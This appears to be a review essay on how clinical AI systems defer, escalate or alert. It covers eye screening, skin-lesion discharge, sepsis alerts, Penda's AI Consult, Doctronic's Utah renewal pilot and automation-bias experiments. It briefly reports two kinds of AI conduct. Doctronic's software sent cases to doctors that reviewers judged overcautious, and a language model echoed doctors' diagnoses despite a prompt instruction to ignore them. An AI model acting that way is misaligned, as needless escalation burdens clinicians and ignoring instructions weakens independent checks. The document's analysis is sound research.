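Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, earlier than any other national programme, according to a review in Retinal Physician. Before people grade the images, the software checks them for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are an early sign of retinopathy. The review also describes a newer deep-learning system, tested on 11 years of Scottish records, that would have left about 44% of screening episodes for people to grade while catching 96.6% of observable disease.

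When Scottish patients' photographs cannot be graded, the next step is an examination with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye. But for years the programme did not routinely enter the results in its central database. The Scottish study of newly diagnosed patients found that 7.6% of those screened had an ungradable image and no slit-lamp result on record. Some of them had presumably been examined, but the database did not show which.

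*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a more recent pilot in which refused images created extra work for patients and staff. At seven primary-care practices in Pacific communities, lay health workers photographed patients' eyes with mobile cameras, partly so that patients would not have to travel to a hospital during working hours. When an image was not good enough for the AI, the patient might have to come back for another session. The workers found this very stressful at first and needed several weeks of on-site support. Testing also revealed problems with differences in retinal pigmentation, even though one of the tools had been developed with New Zealand data. Old hospital software caused further trouble, and staff had to enter each patient's next screening by hand.

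### The doctors who overruled referrals in Navarre

In Navarre, general practitioners (GPs) check retinal photographs first and send suspicious or unreadable ones to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, they have seen NaIA-RD's proposal before looking at the images. Pinto and colleagues compared the GPs' decisions with those proposals for 22,962 screenings.

| GP | Screenings | Agreed with "do not refer" | Agreed with "refer" |
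|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 99.9% | 23.4% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 428 | 98.5% | 29.1% |

The GPs' high agreement with the system's "do not refer" proposals is weak evidence of automation bias. GP 1 referred only 6.3% of patients, and a doctor who ignored the system and referred 6.3% at random would still agree with about 94% of those proposals.

An ophthalmologist re-examined 328 cases in which a GP had overruled a proposed referral, and judged that 306 of them (93%) should have been referred. The sample came only from 2020 and 2021 and included only patients whom the GP had graded as having mild retinopathy, so the percentage may be lower where the GP saw no disease.

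Pinto and colleagues argue that NaIA-RD could safely do the first check alone, because the GPs never found a case of sight-threatening retinopathy that it had missed. But the GPs were unlikely to catch many of its mistakes, especially after seeing its proposal first. In a test on 122 earlier screening decisions, they had caught only 43% of the patients who needed referral, against 94% for NaIA-RD. That test is a better argument for letting the system work alone, though it included only 30 patients who needed referral.

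The GPs did handle one problem better than the software. The share of screenings that NaIA-RD classed as ungradable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, possibly because of the pandemic, before falling to 7% in 2023. Its referral proposals rose to 35%, but the GPs did not refer more patients. Instead, they looked for disease in images they would previously have rejected. This spared the ophthalmologists a surge of work that NaIA-RD alone would have passed on in full, but it meant judging some eyes from poorer images.

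### Skin lesions: discharge without a dermatologist

British skin clinics have gone further than British eye clinics in letting software make the final decision. Urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in the UK rose from 159,430 in 2009–10 to 506,456 in 2019–20, according to *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* reports that only 6.5% of them led to a diagnosis of skin cancer, so software that reliably ruled out cancer could save dermatologists a great deal of time.

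DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and gives a suspected diagnosis. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM went live in October across 18 hospital trusts in south-east England, where it can discharge patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist.

The evidence was still provisional when the rollout began. NICE, which assesses treatments and technology for the National Health Service, recommended DERM in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) only for use while further evidence is collected, a period that NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* gives as three years. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendation unchanged. Meanwhile, Skin Analytics' *Deploying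 DERM in NHS Secondary Care* quotes NHS England guidance from December 2025 that trusts should move to autonomous use "once there is local confidence in implementation practices".

DERM's rules also require a dermatologist to review patients with the two darkest categories of skin, whatever the picture or the score, as the company's founder explains in Daly, *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS*. This is sensible because the evidence for these patients is limited, but it means they benefit less from any time the software saves.

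Skin Analytics set sensitivity targets of at least 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma. *Response*, the company's published reply to critics, reports that DERM exceeded these targets on 8,500 lesions with confirmed outcomes, more than 1,100 of them malignant, and later on about 30,000 lesions from 11 NHS deployments. Among 10,000 urgent referrals, about 650 would be cancers, and a system that only just met the targets would miss between 33 and 65 of them.

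Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out in a commentary that the original data came from two hospital trusts and that the company changed the algorithm partway through. In its reply, the company concedes that the critics were partly right about attrition bias, which arises when patients with missing outcomes differ from the rest. Autonomous discharge could make this bias worse. A discharged patient normally has no biopsy, so a missed cancer will enter the figures only if the patient comes back and someone connects the two visits.

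### Whether the patient is ever examined

A refusal protects a patient only if somebody then examines the eye. Suppose a system refuses a share $r$ of patients and catches a share $s$ of the disease among the others, and a share $a$ of everyone it refers keeps the appointment. If disease is equally common in both groups, the share of people with disease who reach an eye doctor is

$$a\,[(1-r)\,s + r].$$

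At Stanford, $r$ was 36.5% and $s$ was 95.5%, and 69% of the patients whom the AI flagged saw an ophthalmologist within 90 days. If patients whose images the system refused were equally likely to go, about 67% of people with disease would see one. The true figure may be lower, because people may be less willing to take a day off work for an unreadable photograph than for signs of disease. Under the same assumption, a system that never missed a case would raise the 67% only to 69%, while raising attendance by ten percentage points would bring it to about 77%. Patients who came to Stanford's eye institute waited a median of 53 days.

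Quick results seem to help patients complete eye examinations and attend referrals. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that in ACCESS, a randomised American trial, every young person offered an AI examination during a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with only 22% of those referred elsewhere. Of those with abnormal results, 64% saw an eye specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomly assigned 275 patients who needed referral to get results immediately from the AI or later from a human grader. Of those who got immediate results, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

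*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* reports that 35.5% of patients flagged by the AI at Stanford came to the university's own eye institute, compared with 12% after human reading and 11.7% under the hybrid workflow. The AI returned results within 48 hours, while the other two arrangements took up to a week. The comparison was not randomised, and the period of human reading included the first year of the pandemic, so speed may explain only part of the gap. Still, having a specialist re-read refused photographs days later may spare many patients a journey, but some who need to go may not. A clinic with enough staff could avoid this problem by giving drops and taking new photographs, or by having a specialist read the refused ones, before the patient goes home.

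## Decision support in primary care and hospital wards: when the system interrupts and when it escalates

Software that reads medical records can reassess a patient whenever someone enters a new note or test result, whereas eye-screening software assesses a set of photographs once. Its designers therefore also have to decide when it should interrupt clinicians, who may miss errors if it warns them too rarely and learn to ignore the warnings if it interrupts too often.

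### Sepsis alerts and worn-out attention

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold a model that repeatedly scored hospital patients for their risk of it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases.

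That is about eight flagged stays for each true case. Even this ratio overstates how useful the alerts were, because clinicians had often recognised the sepsis themselves. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged stays. If each check took ten minutes, clinicians would spend more than six hours finding one such patient.

When few alerts are correct, clinicians pay less attention to them. This is called alert fatigue, and it happens partly because ignoring an alert is usually the right decision. A doctor who dismissed every one of these alerts unread would be right 88% of the time and would rarely see the consequences of being wrong. A system's sensitivity, $s$, therefore matters less than $s \times q$, where $q$ is the share of correct alerts that clinicians act on. Suppose a strict threshold catches 60% of cases and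 clinicians act on 80% of its correct alerts. They would then act on 48% of all cases. A looser threshold that catches 80% of cases, but tires clinicians until they act on only half of its correct alerts, would lead them to act on 40%.

The number of interruptions matters, as well as the share that prove useful. Most of PRAIM's safety-net alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis either, but only about 1.5% of exams scored high enough to trigger an alert.

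TREWS, a sepsis system developed at Johns Hopkins University, had a better yield. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, reported that it flagged 82% of sepsis cases at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those, or about 2.6 evaluated alerts per confirmed case. That ratio isn't directly comparable with Epic's figure, because the clinicians confirming cases had just read an alert suggesting sepsis, while Wong and colleagues applied a fixed definition to the records.

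Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. After adjustment, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. However, all of these patients had an alert, and clinicians may have responded faster on quieter wards or when the illness was more obvious. The study is therefore weaker evidence for the software than a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

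Both systems have since changed. In 2022 Epic released a revised model that used a new definition of when sepsis begins and that hospitals could train on their own patients' data. TREWS became a commercial product of Bayesian Health.

### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, designed its AI Consult software to limit alert fatigue. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. An early version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a report by Penda and OpenAI, describes a second version that runs automatically.

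Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

- Green means no concerns. A tick appears, and the clinician need not do anything.
- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, and the clinician can open the advice or ignore it.
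- Red means a safety-critical problem. A pop-up appears, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but may leave the decision unchanged.

The clinician decides every case, so coverage is zero and AI Consult belongs with the alert designs. Penda added the green tick late, after clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was coming. It also had to raise the threshold for a red alert, because early versions kept interrupting clinicians about missing details of the patient's history.

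Between January and April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its warnings but did not show them. Nearly 40,000 visits took place, and 108 doctors rated the notes from a random 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main period, from March. The absolute rates are calculated from the published reductions.

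| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | about 28% of visits | about 19% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | about 35% | about 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 50% | 13% |

In the tool's first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been chance. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", where the last response in at least one category was still red. At first this was 35% to 40% among clinicians both with and without the tool, so showing the warnings had made little difference. Penda then fixed slow responses and began what it called active deployment, in which respected colleagues coached clinicians and each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool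 and stayed at 40% among the others.

Clinicians also began to make fewer of the mistakes. The share of visits in which the first response in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool and hardly changed without it. The least responsive clinicians improved, then slipped back towards the end.

Some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the raters saw only the notes. A clinician ranked on red warnings can clear one by treating the patient differently or by writing more, and notes in the AI group became longer. When Korom and colleagues replaced the human raters with OpenAI's models, the measured reduction in treatment errors was about 20% instead of 13%. They acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that a language model rates highly. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

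### What a green tick is worth

Korom and colleagues also report how often the raters found errors in visits that ended in each colour.

| Type of error | Ended red | Ended yellow | Ended green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests ordered | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A third of the treatment plans with a green response contained an error, so a clinician who took the tick as approval would often be wrong. For tests, the colour gave no indication of whether there was an error. The true rates are uncertain because two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly better than chance on whether it contained an error. Still, this is a rare published measurement of how well a warning system performs when it gives no warning. Nobody should use these green responses to decide which visits need no clinician.

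The figures do not show whether the tick made clinicians careless, because they pool visits with and without the tool. Researchers could use Penda's shadow mode to test this by taking visits whose first response was green and comparing later errors between clinicians who saw the tick and clinicians who didn't.

There is some evidence of automation bias, in which clinicians follow the system's bad advice. Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from the earlier, on-request period. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. However, in 118 encounters the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was entirely absent from the final version.

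Penda's own audit of the early version had found no harmful advice in 100 cases. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about 3 in 10,000. The software may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers probably also had different standards for harm. A regulator who received only the internal audit would have had a much more favorable view of the software's safety.

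### The randomised trial

In the 2025 rollout, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool and 4.3% of those treated without it were not feeling better eight days after the visit, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this up with a larger study of outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency referrals and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower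 to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups had very different mixes of clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

The trial's result is compatible with the fall in errors during the rollout. Its designers planned for failures to halve, from 2% to 1%. But if every failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, failures would fall by fewer than 3 per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer to 1 more per 1,000, so the trial could not have detected a benefit that small. It also could not detect rare catches, any one of which may matter more than many small corrections and still leave a two-week failure rate unchanged. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who credits AI Consult with leading her to an infant's heart defect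 that she says she would have missed on another day.

Unlike the rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28% of cases. A high share of sound alerts is probably necessary to keep clinicians' attention, but Penda's results suggest that coaching and feedback are needed too.

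### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with its medical chatbot, with human approval only at the start. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal law do not technically allow this, but that Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

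The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose. It covers about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. Then it approves the renewal or transfers the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

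The software transfers the case to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if answers conflict, if the case falls outside guidelines or if symptoms suggest a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. As in the eye clinics, a bad photograph can leave a patient without a decision or a clinician, unless they think to ask for a doctor.

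Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) instead reported that the first stage covers 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, the average is little more than one patient per drug. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%.

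Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors still approved every renewal. Its percentages are equivalent to the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Requests | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | about 655 | about 65 |
| Transfer to a doctor | 280 | about 193 | about 87 |

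Doctronic's system transferred 28% of cases to doctors, and doctors thought nearly a third of those transfers were overcautious. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. A looser rule would avoid some needless transfers, but most transfers were appropriate, and it would probably approve some of those cases too. A needless transfer takes a doctor a few minutes, while a wrong renewal could leave someone on a harmful drug for three months.

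A second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first objected, and at least one doctor approved in 97% of all cases. This figure is biased in the software's favor because a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease, the software and the doctor would both miss it and would count as agreeing.

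Pharmacy records lack laboratory results, blood pressure readings and notes from recent visits. Utah's AI office acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that such information matters most for chronic disease, which the pilot treats. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage but not require patients to share their full records or take a free video appointment. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding questions about bleeding for people on blood thinners, with any "yes" going to a doctor.

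In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned about only after the launch, and argued that every renewal needs a clinical reassessment. The state refused the next day, pointing out in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first stage, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later stages.

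About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the AI office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most "minor-to-moderate" risk, though outside testers found weaknesses that a determined user could exploit. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage, and the AI office had begun an independent review. Utah has also approved pilots with other companies, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on.

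### Who checks the cases without a warning

| | Sepsis alerts | AI Consult | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the handoff | The software, when a score crosses a threshold | The software, after the clinician fills in a field | The software, the patient or the pharmacist |
| What the person sees | A warning about a patient already in their care | A colour, a reason and a suggested action, during the visit | The information the AI has gathered and its recommendation |
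| Who measures cases without a warning | Researchers, from later records | Outside doctors, on a random sample of notes | Doctronic's doctors: every case at first, then a sample |

When a sepsis alert fails to appear, nurses and doctors are still looking after the patient, and a Penda clinician who sees a green tick has the patient in the room. But once Utah's pilot leaves its first stage, a patient whose renewal the software approves may have no contact with any clinician except the pharmacist. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, so the doctor who first prescribed the drug may not know about the renewal.

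Checks on unflagged cases therefore matter most in Utah, but the company does most of them, using the same incomplete information the software used. The state could learn more by offering a random sample of patients with approved renewals a free appointment, with blood tests where relevant, and counting how often the doctor would have changed or stopped the drug.

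## Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI advice and AI silence

Records from routine care can't show what the same clinician would have decided without the green tick, the alert or the deferral. Experiments come closer because researchers choose what each clinician sees. Most of these experiments test how people respond to wrong advice. Very few test how people respond when they learn that the AI is withholding its advice, although every system that defers cases depends on that response.

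### "The model defers to you"

Jabbour and colleagues ran the most complete test, an online survey of 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases from a set of 45, all based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was, then chose whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the respective standard treatments.

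The first three cases came without AI, and the other six came with a real model's score for each diagnosis. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" wherever the model was badly wrong. Before continuing, they had to confirm they understood that the model might or might not have predicted the condition and that they should judge for themselves.

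The table covers the 28 predictions, out of 135, that the model mostly got wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Treatments given without need | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Wrong AI scores lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten percentage points, and hiding them restored most of the lost accuracy. A simulation based on the clinicians' unaided answers would have predicted accuracy to within two points, but not the mix of errors. Under deferral, missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance, and missed treatments rose by 35% in relative terms, a statistically significant increase.

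On diagnosis, the clinicians seem to have become more cautious without becoming less able. Signal detection theory separates the two with the measure

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false-positive rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. The published averages give a $d'$ of about 0.89 without AI, 0.33 with a wrong score and 0.91 with the score withheld. So when the model deferred, clinicians told the sick from the healthy about as well as they had alone, but they wanted more evidence before naming a condition. The treatment results are worse than that. Clinicians missed more treatments without avoiding any unneeded ones, so they got nothing in return for their caution.

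More caution was also the wrong response to these deferrals. The paper's figures imply that the condition was present for about half of the withheld predictions, compared with about a third of all 135 predictions, so a clinician who knew this should have been readier than usual to diagnose it when the model deferred.

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, despite the comprehension question. They may have favored the diagnoses whose scores they could see, because those came to mind more easily. Or the message may have made cases seem harder and prompted slow, analytic thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as harder, but only by a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, so the last explanation looks weak. Withholding all three scores for some patients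 would help distinguish the other two explanations. If clinicians still missed more diagnoses, the visible scores could not be the reason.

The cases without AI always came first, so another possible explanation is that clinicians may have grown tired or hasty during the survey, which took about 20 minutes. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. False positives differed greatly between them (43% and 21%), but missed diagnoses hardly differed (44% and 46%). The experiment is therefore strong evidence that hiding wrong scores prevents false positives, but weaker evidence that the deferral message itself causes missed diagnoses.

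The deferral rule was also far better than any real one. Jabbour and colleagues picked the withheld predictions by hand, knowing the right answers, and the model was correct on only 10% of them. It was correct on 91% of the other 107, and seeing those scores raised clinicians' accuracy from 80% to about 85%. Weighting the two sets by size gives clinicians an overall accuracy of about 77% without AI, 79% with every score shown and 81% with deferral. A real rule would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones, which could easily erase deferral's two-point advantage over showing every score. The clinicians were also answering a survey for a $50 gift card, under less pressure than when treating a patient who can't breathe, so errors on a ward might be more or less common.

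### One question or several

An earlier experiment found that telling people that an AI had deferred helped them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 images. Participants saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

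| Accuracy | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the note led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. The prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same images. When the AI was right, most people were already right, and seeing its prediction without the note raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people were guessing, and seeing its prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points.

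Part of the harm comes from the choice of images. Bondi and colleagues chose images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, but it was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred. At that rate, the same two effects would nearly cancel, leaving a loss of about 0.7 points.

The message may have helped here and not in the hospital cases because the participants were mostly amateurs, who may have had more attention to spare. The tasks also differed in a way that matters for design. Participants had one question to answer about each photograph, so a deferral left them with no other advice from the AI. Clinicians had three questions to answer about each patient with respiratory failure. A clinician who saw a high score for pneumonia and a deferral on heart failure already had one explanation for the breathlessness, and might look less hard for another.

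If partial silence is the problem, a system that either clears a whole mammogram or passes it on without comment should be safer than software that reports some findings on a chest X-ray and withholds others. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Bondi and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other datasets or to experts. They mainly compare overall accuracy, which could rise even if people missed more animals.

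### Wrong advice on images

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
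|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops in accuracy overstate the harm compared with using no AI, because correct suggestions presumably raised the first figure by helping some readers. A wrong rating on the mammogram scale also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Still, many hospitals rely on experience as a safeguard, and even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of these mammograms correctly.

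Experience protected readers better against wrong AI advice in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as completely normal fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each group provided only 30 such readings, so the true effect on experts may not be zero. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, wrong scores likewise lowered the accuracy of physician assistants and nurse practitioners by 21 points and that of physicians by only 6.

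In a 2023 randomised experiment, a group led by Jabbour gave clinicians advice from a systematically biased model. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the advice lowered their accuracy, and visual explanations, which might have helped them spot bad reasons for the model's answers, did not remove the effect. The same paper cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although some of the explanations contained errors.

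*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a plausible reason from five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A highlighted patch on an X-ray rarely meets that condition, because the doctor still has to read the X-ray to know whether the patch matters.

These experiments measure how badly a wrong answer misleads people, but the harm in practice also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 2.3% of 5,264 assisted readings, while 9.1% of readings went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one with its help. Even if every wrong answer had misled the pathologist, the AI would have corrected far more diagnoses than it spoiled. But people are less likely to catch errors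 from a generally reliable system, so experiments with many planted errors may understate how often each error misleads people in practice.

### Advice from language models

A language model can back a wrong diagnosis with a convincing argument. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how well doctors trained in using AI cope with this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 2025 trial in Pakistan involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

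Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on each of those was about 28 points. The gap appeared even though using the advice was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

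The trial had no group without AI and no group without training, so it does not show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the training helped. It does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to rely on.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's real mistakes instead of planted ones. In the study, 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA and the sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

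The citations had a large influence on which answers they changed.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Using citations this way is mostly sensible, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians found a supporting source and 66% of the others. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the citations may not have caused all of the difference, because physicians already persuaded by an answer may have judged its sources more favorably. The result is still awkward for deferral systems, because people are least likely to catch wrong answers that appear to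 have evidence behind them.

Access to a good model doesn't guarantee better decisions. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Everett, Bunning and colleagues got better results on the same written cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with the AI. The AI alone scored 87%, so the doctors added nothing measurable to it on these cases. But written cases favor the model because somebody has already taken the history and chosen the relevant facts.

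### Judging first, forced reflection and warnings

One possible remedy is to have clinicians decide before they see the AI's answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's answers along with the X-ray. The others had to record a provisional judgment first and could revise it after seeing the AI's answers.

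Radiologists who judged a case before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Judging first therefore made them more independent of the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. This independence improves accuracy only if the person is right in most of the disagreements, and here the AI was more accurate than the radiologists. Judging first took no longer overall. The order made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life.

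Everett and colleagues compared showing doctors the AI's opinion before they gave their own with showing it afterwards. Overall scores did not differ significantly, at 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, but doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The order also affected the language model's output. When the model had already received the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, even though its prompt included an instruction to ignore them, compared with 3% when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore run the model before giving it the doctor's view, and hold the result until the doctor has answered.

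*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a variant in which people saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted their first judgment, much as PRAIM's radiologists saw alerts. In these conflicts, people kept their first judgment 84% of the time when it was correct and 41% of the time when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of presenting the advice. Showing advice this way suits systems whose false alarms do more harm than their missed chances to correct someone, which is seldom true of cancer screening.

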